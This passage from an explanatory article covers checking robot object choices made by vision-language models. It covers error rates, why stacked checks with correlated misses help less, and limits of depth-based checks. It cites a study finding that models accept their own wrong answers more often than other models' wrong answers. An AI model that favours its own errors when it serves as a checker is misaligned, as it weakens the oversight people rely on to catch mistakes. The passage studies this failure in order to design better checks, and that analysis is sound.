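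$$1-0.9^6 \approx 47\%$$

of trials. Across 61 test cases, Gemini 3 Flash answered every check correctly, while GPT-5.2 was right 58.2% of the time. GPT-5.2 sometimes reported an empty gripper after a successful grasp, and the robot completed none of its 20 sorting trials when it relied on that model.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

A second check helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If two checks each catch 80% of wrong choices and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both, or two of the 50 wrong choices in the first example. But the 10 that the first check misses are probably the hardest to detect. If the second check uses the same model and misses 80% of those, eight remain. The second check can also add false alarms. If it wrongly rejects 10% of the 855 right choices that passed the first check, the robot stops about 86 more times.

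The overlap can be even greater when the model that chose the object also checks it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on medical image questions. Each model judged wrong answers from all six in a fresh conversation, without knowing which model had produced them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds of acceptance, meaning the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting, were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher for its own.

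Suppose a checker accepts 20% of another model's wrong choices. If its odds of accepting its own wrong choices were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, it would accept about 37% to 68% of them. Out of 50 wrong choices, it would miss 18 to 34 instead of 10. The effect may be larger or smaller for household objects than for medical images. Using a checker from another developer should help, but Sato and colleagues found that models from different families often made errors on the same referring expressions.

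A depth-based check doesn't use written labels, so the word "MUG" can't mislead its distance calculation the way it can mislead the VLM. But the check may still depend on the VLM for its inputs. If the VLM has marked a white teapot as the kettle, the check will measure every distance from the teapot and may confirm the wrong mug.
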